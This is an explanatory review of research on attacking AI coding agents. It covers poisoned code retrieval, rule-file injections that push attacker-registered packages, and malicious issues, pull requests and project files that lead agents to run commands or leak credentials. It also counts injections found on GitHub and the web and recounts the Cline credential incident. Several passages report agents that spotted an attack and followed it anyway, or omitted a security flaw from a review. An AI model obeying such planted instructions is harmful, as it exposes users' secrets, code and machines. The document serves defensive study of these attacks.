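Some assistants search a collection of code for examples similar to the request and add the best matches to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented code generation. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted vulnerable examples in a collection of about 12,000 secure functions. They tested four models with two search methods, one matching by meaning and the other by keywords. The table shows the share of generated code judged vulnerable for two of the models, with one retrieved example per request.

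| Planted examples | GPT-4o, meaning | CodeLlama, meaning | GPT-4o, keywords | CodeLlama, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| 1, chosen for the request | 42% | 48% | 30% | 33% |
| 9, chosen for the request | 47% | 53% | 33% | 37% |
| About 2,400, chosen without knowing the request | 32% | 36% | 29% | 35% |

According to the abstract, a single poisoned example can compromise up to 48% of the generated code. But 29% was vulnerable without it, so the example added 19 percentage points.

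The search method mattered more than the model. With one planted example, the search by meaning returned vulnerable code for 38% of requests and the keyword search for 5%, so the better search tool made the attack more effective. Knowing the request in advance mattered even more. An attacker who did not know it needed 9,642 planted examples to get vulnerable code into 35% of prompts.

The set-up favoured the attacker because the dataset contained a vulnerable version of every function, so an attacker who knew the request could plant a flawed copy of the function the programmer wanted. However, Lin and colleagues did not tune the examples to any model, and when the system searched by meaning, one example raised the rate by 16 to 19 points in all four models.

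A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable. In a manual check, its accuracy ranged from 72% for C++ to 84% for Python, so the absolute rates of vulnerable code are rough. If the judge's error rates were the same with and without poisoning, the true increase would be larger than the measured one. Lin and colleagues ran no functional tests and measured only the code's similarity to reference code, which poisoning barely changed.

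In *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), the attacker makes planted code more persuasive by adding false claims that it is secure. The paper sensibly counts an attack as successful only if the planted example reaches the model and the output contains the chosen flaw. The attacker still has to anticipate the programming task. *ImportSnare* (2025) describes a related threat in which planted documentation leads a model to recommend a malicious software package.

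### Made-up package names

Most programs rely on packages, which are ready-made code that a programmer installs by name from a public registry. Code models sometimes suggest a plausible package name that doesn't exist. Anyone can then register the name and publish hostile code under it, and a programmer who follows the model's suggestion will install and run that code.

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that doesn't depend on guessing which package names models will invent by mistake. The attacker chooses a name, publishes a package under it, and shares a rule file that tells agents to use that package instead of a well-known one. The victim has to adopt the rule file, but the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's agent, model or task.

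The October 2026 study covered eight agent frameworks and 13 models. Its harmless stand-ins for malicious packages worked like the originals, printed a message when used, and came from a private registry. The agents ran without asking for confirmation. Wang and colleagues measured how often the final code imported the made-up package, and how often that code also used the package and ran without an error, which is a weaker requirement than passing functional tests.

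They included only tasks on which the unattacked agent had imported the real package, so the rate without the attack is zero by construction. This matters less here than in the renaming experiments, because an agent is very unlikely to produce the attacker's exact package name by chance.

| Test | Imported the package | Also ran and used it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hand-written instruction, five open models in OpenHands | 15.0% | 11.4% |
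| Attack tuned to each of those models | 79.3% | 67.7% |
| Tuned on one open model, then used on GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| Same, on Cursor with two model settings | 86.2% | 84.7% |
| Same, on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Changes across several files of existing projects | 18.6% | 16.3% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that their attack did over five times as well as the hand-written instruction. But the hand-written instruction is a weak baseline. An older general-purpose attack, also tuned automatically, led to an import in about 45% of tasks.

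The attack transferred well to other models and agents, but much less well to tasks in existing projects. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger amount of surrounding code, which makes the hostile instruction a smaller part of the context. The existing files already imported the real package, which may also have led the agents to use it. The 18.6% comes from only 43 tasks, so its confidence interval is wide, from 10% to 33%.

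In OpenHands, more capable models tended to follow the hostile rule more often. Wang and colleagues think this is because these models follow instructions more faithfully. Newer models have replaced the Claude and GPT versions in the study and may behave differently.

A final success rate can leave out cases in which an agent tried to use a hostile package and then reversed course. On 87 tasks involving NumPy, a common package for numerical work, Claude Code's final code used the made-up package 27 times. In three of those cases, the agent had identified the instruction as an attack and followed it anyway. In another 33 cases, it tried to import the package, found that it was not installed, and went back to the real one. It refused out of suspicion in 16 cases and ignored the instruction without comment in 11. The 33 reversals count as failed attacks in the study, but on a machine that already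 had the package, the first import could have run the hostile code.

Wang and colleagues tested five defences, all detectors that examine text for injected instructions, on 100 ordinary rule files and 100 poisoned ones.

| Detector | Poisoned files missed | Ordinary files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
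| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

Rule files are hard to screen because legitimate ones also consist of instructions. If one in 100 downloaded rule files were poisoned, PIShield would raise about 14 false alarms for every real detection. Wang and colleagues tested the detectors on files alone, so they did not measure how often attacks succeed against an agent protected by a detector.

### Telling an induced flaw from an ordinary one

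A made-up package name that matches an attacker's package is strong evidence on its own that hostile context changed the code. Most other flaws are not, because an SQL injection flaw caused by hostile context can look exactly like one the model would have written anyway. For those flaws, a tester has to run the same task again with different context and compare how often the flaw appears.

Published baselines can't replace these runs. Basic and Giaretta (2026) chose not to compare vulnerability rates across studies in their review, *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation*, because the studies used different tasks, datasets and set-ups.

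Sun and colleagues provide a good model for the comparison. In one experiment, they had agents write the same web application in projects that differed only in whether the neighbouring applications were secure, insecure or absent. They then attacked each finished application to check for vulnerabilities. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4% compared with no neighbours. The gap between secure and insecure context in their C and C++ projects was much larger, at 35.4 points, so the effect of context in one kind of project is a poor guide to its effect in another.

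For a suspect file, the tester should include these versions:

1. The file as found.
2. The same file with the suspect content replaced by a safe equivalent. Deleting the file could remove information that the task requires.
3. The file with a meaningless change of similar size, such as random names. This shows how much any edit affects the output.

Each run should start in a fresh session, with the same model, settings and judge. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Claude Code's flaw rates in the renaming experiment were 25% and 10%, and a tester would need about 100 runs of each version to tell those rates apart. Ten runs without a flaw are too few to rule out a difference.

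The rates also give an estimate of how many flaws the hostile context caused:

share caused by the context = (rate with hostile context − control rate) / rate with hostile context

For CodeLlama with one planted example, the share of vulnerable outputs attributable to the hostile context is (48 − 29) / 48, or about 40%. The other 60% would probably have been vulnerable anyway. For Claude Code with misleading names, the share is 60% when random names are the control. The formula assumes that hostile context never prevents a flaw. It also gives only an average, so it can't establish the cause of a particular flaw.

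Researchers often remove tasks on which the model writes the flaw without an attack. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), an experiment with poisoned benchmark tasks, dropped two combinations of flaw and model for this reason. Removing such tasks makes an attack's effect easier to see, but the success rate on the remaining tasks does not apply to everyday work, which includes tasks like those removed. Testers should also rerun the selected tasks without the attack, because on some of them the model will have avoided the flaw by luck in the first check.

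Asking the agent about its code can help narrow the search for the cause of a flaw. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain their choices, they attributed the flawed code to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. Such an explanation may be wrong, but the tester can use it to decide which file to replace first.

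## Testing whether hostile context makes a coding agent act

The poisoned rule files and misleading names in the previous section changed the code that agents wrote. Hostile material can also lead an agent with terminal access to run a command, which takes effect before anyone reviews it. Four tests from 2025 and 2026 measured how often this happens. Attack success rates ranged from zero to over 95%, largely because the tests covered very different situations.

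### An instruction in a rule file

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes AIShellJack, a test that Liu, Zhao and colleagues built in 2025. They put a hostile instruction in a rule file, gave the assistant an ordinary coding task and recorded the commands it executed. Their 314 instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks on computer systems. They tested the assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot on five existing codebases, using models that included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test ran automatically, presumably with the assistants set to run commands without user approval.

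The attacks succeeded 41% to 84% of the time. Rates were similar for projects in different programming languages, so the spread probably comes from the assistant, the model or the type of command. Some commands only mapped a project's folders, while more serious ones created user accounts or scheduled jobs that would keep running later.

The attacker didn't need to know the layout of the victim's machine. When instructed to find cloud credentials, an assistant first searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home folder.

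These conditions favoured the attacker because the victim had already installed the hostile rule file, which coding agents typically treat as trusted instructions. The tested versions of Cursor and Copilot date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how either product behaves today.

### A script the agent runs

In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues published CIPR, a benchmark of poisoned software projects. They used 20 popular open-source projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. The main experiment tested Codex with GPT-5.4 on four tasks, four ways of wording the request, three sets of added instructions and two versions of the attack, with one run of each combination:

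4 × 4 × 3 × 20 × 2 = 1,920 runs

The agent ran in an isolated container, where it could do anything without asking permission. An attack counted as successful if a secret reached a server that the researchers monitored.

| Task | Poisoned file | Attack success rate | Alert rate | Task completed | Completed with no theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the project | Configuration | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
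| Run its tests | Test | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% |
| Fix a reported bug | Test | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% |
| Add a requested feature | Test | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% |

The attack succeeded over five times as often when the user asked the agent to run tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug, although the poison was in the same kind of file. Zhu and colleagues give the ratio as 4.5, which doesn't match their reported rates. The comparison with installing a project is harder to interpret, because both the task and the poisoned file changed.

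In many of these successful attacks, the poisoned files contained working code, and the agent triggered it by doing what its user had asked. A programmer who ran the same tests by hand could have triggered it too, so these cases do not show an agent obeying a hostile instruction.

Zhu and colleagues also recorded whether the agent had read the poisoned file. Their percentages for runs with no added instructions correspond to these counts:

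| Task | Thefts when the agent had read the file | Thefts when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Install the project | 37 of 140 runs (26%) | 11 of 22 runs (50%) |
| Run its tests | 59 of 115 runs (51%) | 12 of 44 runs (27%) |

In 23 of the 119 thefts, the agent had never read the file, so the file's text can't have influenced it. A filter that looks for instructions addressed to a model would not flag an ordinary script.

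Reading the configuration file seems to have helped during installation. In one project, an agent installing the software inspected the file, noticed the hostile code and warned the user. When asked to run the same project's tests, it treated the file as part of the test setup and executed it. There were few runs in which the agent did not read the file, so the difference between the tasks is approximate.

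The wording of the request had a smaller effect. The attack succeeded in 25.8% of runs with the standard wording and 20.5% with very short, vague requests. Zhu and colleagues give two incompatible explanations for this drop. In their main results, they suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore more thoroughly and discover the poisoned files, but in their case study they conclude that the agent does less work and stops before reaching them.

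The evidence fits the second explanation better. In runs with no added instructions, the agent read the poisoned file about equally often with either wording (82.5% and 83.9%), and the vague request did not produce more warnings. In the paper's example, the vague request cut tool calls from 52 to 37 and test commands from six to two. But that example involves resolving an issue, and the vague request did not lower the average success rate for bug fixes or new features. The whole drop in success rate came from installing projects and running tests.

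Vague requests are not a sensible defence, because they also lowered the share of completed tasks from 62.3% to 54.7%. The statistical evidence that they improve security is fairly weak (p = 0.036), and the researchers had chosen these request styles because they stood out in a trial on part of the same benchmark.

They then compared agents, using no added instructions. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the alert rate.

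| Task | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the project | 29.6% / 30.9% | 23.8% / 36.2% | 12.2% / 21.8% | 7.6% / 20.1% |
| Run its tests | 44.7% / 8.2% | 41.9% / 10.6% | 13.1% / 2.5% | 12.2% / 11.5% |
| Fix a reported bug | 4.4% / 1.2% | 10.6% / 3.8% | 0.6% / 0.0% | 4.6% / 0.7% |
| Add a requested feature | 11.9% / 1.2% | 15.6% / 0.6% | 5.0% / 0.0% | 1.9% / 2.5% |
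| All tasks | 22.6% / 10.5% | 23.0% / 12.8% | 7.7% / 6.0% | 6.6% / 8.5% |

GPT-5.4 was about three times as vulnerable in Codex as in OpenCode, an open-source agent. This suggests that the software around a model greatly affects its vulnerability, although OpenCode may have seemed less vulnerable only because it did less. In the paper's inventory of runs, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 36.8% of tasks and OpenCode completed 20.6%.

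The same inventory lists Claude Code as completing none of its 610 tasks. Either the runs or the scoring went wrong, so its 6.6% is poor evidence of resistance. The paper also gives two completion rates for Codex on the same tasks, 36.8% in the inventory and 64.3% elsewhere.

### A request in an issue

An issue is harder to treat as untrusted, because the user has asked the agent to resolve it. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested malicious issues on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, and 66.5% got past every safeguard. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* reports that the researchers turned six genuine issues from two Python projects into 696 hostile variants. They ran each variant in six combinations of agent and model, with the same developer request each time, and counted 2,776 unsafe actions in 4,176 runs.

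The result depended heavily on what the issue asked for. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026) gives these rates:

| Requested action | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Install a hostile package | 96.6% |
| Weaken the agent's own safety settings | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that runs again later | 59.8% |
| Start thousands of processes or threads | 24.9% |

The average of these four rates is 66.5%. If the benchmark had contained only package installations, the overall rate would have been 96.6%.

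Many legitimate issues also require installing packages. An agent that installs nearly every package an issue mentions may not be distinguishing safe requests from hostile ones. To find out, a tester would need to know how often the agent installs harmless packages in otherwise identical issues.

Singh and colleagues conclude that refusals came almost entirely from the models and not from the software around them. The rates for individual combinations of model and software support this. GPT-5.3 Codex carried out the unsafe action in 84.8% of runs in Codex Desktop, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.1% of runs in Claude Code. Each model had exactly the same rate in Cursor, according to *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026) by Hyrax, which sells code-review software. The published average for Cursor implies that GPT-5.4 also had the same rate in Cursor and Codex Desktop, 73.6%.

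Such close agreement is suspicious in a sample of this size. Five of the six ways of delivering the hostile text, including issue comments and linked websites, also had identical success rates of 72.2%. Many of the 696 variants probably behaved like copies of one another, in which case the 4,176 runs contain much less information than the same number of independent runs would. Promptfoo cautions that the overall rate does not represent issues in general or rank the vendors.

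### A stranger's pull request

Some projects have an agent review every pull request automatically. The agent runs on the hosting site's servers with credentials for the project, and on a public project almost anyone can submit a pull request. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on GitHub itself, using temporary projects they owned. They ran each of 11 attacks five times on workflows built around Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline that ran without human approval.

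A program usually checked the state of the project afterwards to determine whether an attack had succeeded. For attacks meant to make the agent omit a security flaw from its review, a language model judged the result and the researchers checked its verdicts.

The attacks succeeded in 15 (65%) of the 23 pairings of attack and workflow that the researchers tried. That rate is almost the same as the overall rate for malicious issues, but the two are hardly comparable because successes here include stolen credentials, misleading reviews and an attack that only wasted about $1.11 of the project owner's money per pull request.

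Whether an attack succeeded often depended on where the attacker put the hostile instruction. It could go in the pull request's description or in a rule file among the proposed changes. The agents' software loaded that rule file as guidance from the project's owner, even though nobody had accepted the changes. The table shows the number of successful attacks for each model, excluding the one that only wasted money.

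| Model | Pull request description or issue | Rule file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

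Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 resisted all of these attacks in descriptions and issues, but both followed every hostile rule file. However, the attack that wasted money did work on GPT-5 when placed in a description.

In one of the rule-file attacks, Claude's review omitted a security flaw that Claude reported when the file was absent. The agent ran no hostile command, so a test that only recorded commands would have marked the run as safe.

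Each attack on GitHub had the same outcome in all five runs, but Isbarov and colleagues point out that five failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%. They also had a model reword two of the attacks ten times each and tested the new versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 attempts through a rule file succeeded and all 20 through a description failed, which is good evidence that location mattered more than wording for that model.

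The hosting site can also matter. An attempted credential theft placed in the description failed on GitHub and in all five runs on GitLab, but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that the agent on Hugging Face doesn't separate descriptions from trusted instructions, but they did not confirm this.

Running the attacks on a live site also showed that outsiders couldn't carry out one of them. The attack, delivered through the error messages of a failed build, worked five times out of five from the project owner's account, but GitHub never started the workflow for an outsider's account. A simulation would probably have reported a serious vulnerability. Simulations can also miss real attacks, because some of the credentials an attacker could steal exist only on the live machine.

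### Why the rates differ

| Test | Agents and models | Task and hostile material | Permissions | Trials | What counted as success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIShellJack (2025) | Cursor and Copilot, with models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary coding tasks, instruction in a rule file | Terminal access, presumably with automatic approval | 314 instructions, five codebases | The agent executed the hostile command | 41% to 84% |
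| CIPR (August 2026) | Codex with GPT-5.4 in the main experiment | Installing, testing or changing a project, script in a project file | Everything allowed inside a container | 1,920 runs, 20 projects | A secret reached the researchers' server | 8.6% to 45.5%, depending on the task |
| IssueTrojanBench (July 2026) | Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, with GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Resolving an issue, instruction in the issue or related material | Products as deployed | 4,176 runs, six original issues | The agent carried out the unsafe action | 24.9% to 96.6%, depending on the action |
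| GitInject (June 2026, revised November) | Workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, several models | Mostly reviewing a pull request, instruction in its text or in a rule file | Project credentials, no human approval | 11 attacks, five runs each | Stolen data, a misleading review or wasted money | 15 of 23 pairings |

Attack success rates against GPT-5.4 varied widely across three of these tests. None of four attacks worked in automated reviews. In poisoned projects, the success rate was 7.7% in OpenCode and 22.6% in Codex, and with malicious issues it was 73.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 6.6% in poisoned projects to 41.1% with malicious issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also followed 11.4% of the injections in CodeIPI, the Inspect Evals test that warned agents about them.

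The user's task accounts for part of this range because it determines what the agent reads and runs. A request to run the tests leads the agent to run a poisoned test file, while an agent fixing a bug may never run that file. An agent asked to resolve an issue has a reason to install a package that the issue describes as necessary.

An agent's permissions determine which attacks can succeed. Isbarov and colleagues changed the settings of their workflows and repeated nine successful attacks. Six still worked when they stopped GitHub from leaving a project credential on the agent's disk, and five still worked when they removed the agents' general shell access. Neither change stopped the attacks on the agent's judgement, because those attacks didn't need the credential or a shell.

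Two tests ran one model in several agents. The choice of agent made a threefold difference in the test with poisoned projects and almost none in the test with malicious issues. This may be because a malicious issue contains instructions for a specific action, which any of the agents can carry out once the model complies. In a poisoned project, the outcome depends more on how many files the agent opens and how many tests it runs, which vary between agents. OpenCode's lower completion rate may also explain some of the gap.

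Newer models did better in some of these tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 rejected the rule-file attacks that earlier models from the same companies had followed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview followed both. In poisoned projects, GPT-5.5 was no safer than GPT-5.4. None of the four tests includes GPT-6 Astra or any later model, so they don't measure how vulnerable the newest agents are.

The rate also depends on how each test defines success. If a theft fails only because the agent has no network connection, CodeIPI still counts it as a successful attack, while CIPR does not, so averaging their rates would be meaningless.

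### What to vary and what to hold fixed

An overall rate for an agent is an average over the tasks in the test. If a user gives the agent task t in a share wₜ of cases, and attacks succeed at a rate rₜ on that task, then

overall rate = Σₜ wₜ rₜ

The main CIPR experiment weighted four tasks equally, giving an overall rate of about 23% for Codex with GPT-5.4. Reweighting the same results gives 12% for someone who fixes bugs 90% of the time and runs tests 10% of the time, and 37% for someone who runs tests 60% of the time and installs projects 40% of the time. All three rates apply only if every project is poisoned.

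The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Claude Code had a slightly lower overall rate than OpenCode in that benchmark, 6.6% against 7.7%. But for a user who fixes bugs 80% of the time and runs tests otherwise, Claude Code's rate is higher, at about 6% against 3%. These rates are based on few successes, and Claude Code's completion problem makes them even less reliable, but the same reversal could happen in a better test.

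Weighting results realistically also requires evidence about where attackers place hostile text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examines this on GitHub. Without such evidence, a tester can still report results for each task and channel separately.

To find out what causes a difference, the tester should change one condition at a time and keep the project, model version, hostile material and judge the same. The published results suggest these comparisons:

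- Give the agent different tasks in the same poisoned project, including at least one that executes the poisoned file.
- Put the same instruction in an issue, a pull request description and a rule file.
- Run the same model in two agents, and compare how much work each completes as well as how often the attack succeeds.
- Repeat the attack without network or shell access, and again with a person approving commands. CIPR and GitInject did not test human approval.
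- Run the project's normal installation and test commands from a simple script, with no agent. This shows which attacks would affect anyone who used the project.
- Replace the hostile request with a harmless one of the same kind, such as installing a genuine package.

Paired comparisons can reveal a large effect in few runs. Isbarov and colleagues tested the same two attacks in a rule file and in a description, using the seven models that had followed rule files. In ten of the 14 comparisons, the attack worked only in the rule file, and in the other four it worked in both places. In the two remaining models, no attack worked only in the description. If location made no difference, all ten differences would favour the same location only about once in 500 times. That calculation probably overstates the evidence because it treats the comparisons as independent, although they reuse two attacks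 on related models.

Defences also need comparative testing. *RepoGuardBench* compares eight lightweight defences on four sizes of one open model, and scores both the agent's repairs and its resistance to injection. Vendors that report a single rate usually leave out such comparisons.

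## Checking test results against attacks found in the wild

Every test in the previous section began with hostile text already in place, so the results estimate how often an attack works once it reaches an agent, but not how often anyone tries one. In 2026 three groups searched public text for real attempts, one on GitHub and two on the open web, and several companies described attacks on live projects.

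### Hidden text on GitHub

In November 2026, Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo of the security company Radware published the first large count of prompt injections on a code-hosting site, in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* They looked for text that GitHub doesn't display to people but passes in full to agents. Nearly all of it is in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that aren't displayed.

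The researchers collected every public issue and pull request opened from June to September 2026, about 95 million. An archive reaching back to August 2025 supplied another 48 million items, including comments. Of the 143 million, 4.9 million contained hidden text, and two language models narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI agent. But 7,890 of those held only text that GitHub had copied from a project's own template, not text written by the person posting. Reviewers read the remaining 5,251 and kept 2,281, or 16 per million items collected.

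Nakibly and Babo count a text as an attack if it is meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. The language models had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, nearly 24 times as many, and missed 11 of the 43.

| Use of hidden text | Findings | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims a task so that other agents leave it alone |
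| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A programmer asks an AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Restricting contributors' agents | 345 | 15% | A template reserves one section for a human author |
| Attack | 43 | 2% | An outsider asks an agent to send away the project's credentials |

The attackers chose their targets with some care. Twenty-four attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and 17 of these addressed a triage agent, which sorts and labels new issues. Nineteen attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the project's workflow files first.

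Nineteen attacks were meant to steal credentials or other secrets. Eight were meant to falsify an agent's verdict, for instance by making a triage agent approve an issue. The other 16 were meant to make the agent do something else for the attacker. In one of these, a user of a small game bot requested a feature that would secretly award them a million points.

A single account wrote 11 of those 16, posting the same issue in 11 of its own repositories to make visiting agents promote its projects. Without that account the total is 32 attacks, or one in 4.5 million items. The June count also falls from 15 to 4, which makes the monthly counts from June to September 4, 5, 8 and 4, with no sign of growth. Six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack ran. Nakibly and Babo still counted them, because those services can receive real secrets.

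On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, and only one of the attacked projects had removed the hostile item. Closing an issue does not remove its text, so agents can still read it later.

README files, which introduce a project to visitors, contained even fewer attacks. Nakibly and Babo found attacks in four of the two million most popular repositories and in none of 250,000 new ones. A project's maintainers write its README, so putting an attack there would usually mean attacking their own users.

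Harmless hidden text is growing much faster than attacks. Projects' use of hidden text to coordinate their own agents rose fivefold in four months, from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests. Attackers could exploit this, because anyone who can comment can post a note that looks like the project's own. In ten projects, 47 of the projects' own notes recorded an approval or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real notes, but they did not check whether the agents verify who wrote a note.

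The count of 43 is a lower bound. It excludes instructions in visible text, titles, code and rule files, although rule files were among the most effective channels in tests. It also omits two malicious issues that the monitoring company Datadog received in February 2026, perhaps because their instructions were visible or because the archive missed them. The archive also has limited coverage of comments, since it held only about 2% of GitHub's new issues by August 2026.

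### Replaying the attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo then gave all 43 attacks to five models, each with short instructions for the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The models could request a shell command or another tool, but the tools were simulated. Each model gave one response to each item as posted and one to the same item with its HTML comments removed.

| Model | Carried out the attack | Pointed out the injection | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with comments removed |
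|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, carried out eight of the attacks, one of them only partly, a rate of 19% (confidence interval 10% to 33%). Seven of the eight were among the 17 attacks on triage agents, a rate of 41%. Because triage runs on every new issue, projects have a good reason to use a small, cheap model for it, so the agents that strangers can most easily reach may also be the easiest to fool.

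For the other four models, zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%, or about 11% if the 11 copies of one account's issue count as a single attempt. Some of this resistance was of little use to a maintainer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to about half of the items, so it blocked the attack without doing the task. GPT-5.6 Terra always answered but rarely mentioned the injection.

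No model carried out an attack once the HTML comments were removed. This was almost guaranteed, because all 43 attacks were in HTML comments and the scoring excluded any action that a model also took on the version without comments. The result is weak evidence about attacks in visible text.

Removing every HTML comment would also delete the other 2,238 findings, including notes that projects rely on to run their agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing hidden text only when an outsider wrote it. That rule would miss 13 of the 43 attacks, which came from the account that owned the repository. In 11 of those 13, the account was promoting itself.

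The replay can't show how often the attacks worked on their real targets. The researchers had only one response per item, so they had to judge multi-step attacks by the first response. The real agents may also run older models, or have instructions and safeguards that the replay lacked.

### Hostile text on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages. That is about 13 instructions per million addresses, close to GitHub's 16 findings per million items. Both figures include harmless text, so neither is a rate of attacks. On the web, site owners used injections to disrupt AI systems, improve their own reputation, protect their content and detect bots. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display.

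The two searches worked differently, so their similar totals may be partly a coincidence. According to Nakibly and Babo, Khodayari and colleagues matched pages against a list of 3,963 telltale phrases. Nakibly and Babo tried a similar list on a month of GitHub text and found 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials with 13 models and four ways of presenting a page. Models followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of trials, with the highest rates for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Preserving the page's structure lowered the rate. Smaller models were the most vulnerable in both replays, although the instructions and tasks differed.

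Google reported in April 2026 on its own search of Common Crawl. Its researchers looked for known phrases, had the Gemini model classify the matches and then checked the results by hand. They found mostly pranks, advice to AI summarisers, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete a visitor's files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners and did not use the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

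Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be, for example, from 25 pages to 33. The archive excludes most social media, and the pages people browse may differ from what a coding agent retrieves. GitHub is therefore the better guide for agents that handle issues.

### Attacks on live projects

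The clearest case with victims involves Cline, a coding agent that programmers run in an editor or from the command line. In December 2025 its maintainers set up a Claude-based agent to sort new issues and allowed it to run shell commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) says he privately warned Cline on 1 January that a stranger could take over this agent by filing an issue, and could then obtain the credentials used to publish Cline. He received no useful reply and published the flaw on 9 February.

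Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms the delay and reports that the company removed the agent within 30 minutes of Khan's post and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong credential for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one working. On 17 February someone used the exposed credential to publish an altered version of Cline. This version stayed available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program, on users' machines without their consent. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that roughly 4,000 systems were affected.

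It is less certain that an injected instruction started the attack. The Next Web presents this as fact, but neither Cline's nor Khan's first-hand account establishes it. Cline explains how an injection could have exposed the credentials but does not identify an issue that did so. Khan tested the flaw only on a copy of the project. He saw signs that someone had tampered with Cline's build process around the start of February, and he considers the triage agent the most obvious way in, though this is unconfirmed.

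In late February and early March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an autonomous AI agent, attacked repositories at six organisations using both injected instructions and ordinary software flaws. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes the attack on Datadog, where the account used two issues to try to make a Claude-based triage agent relabel every open issue or edit the file that lists the code's owners. The triage agent recognised both attempts and carried on with its normal task.

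On the same day, the account exploited a programming error in a different Datadog workflow that involved no language model. It ran its own code and pushed a harmless commit, but Datadog's access rules kept it from reaching the main branch or important secrets. Orca Security lists a third injection attempt in the campaign, against a project called ambient-code. All three reported injections failed, but the same account broke into the awesome-go and Trivy projects through ordinary workflow flaws.

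Microsoft (2026) observed an injected instruction succeed against a working bot. In a copy of a large documentation project, a hostile issue led the AI bot to propose a change that would have stolen visitors' login sessions if anyone had accepted it. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to try out attacks, and describes no victims.

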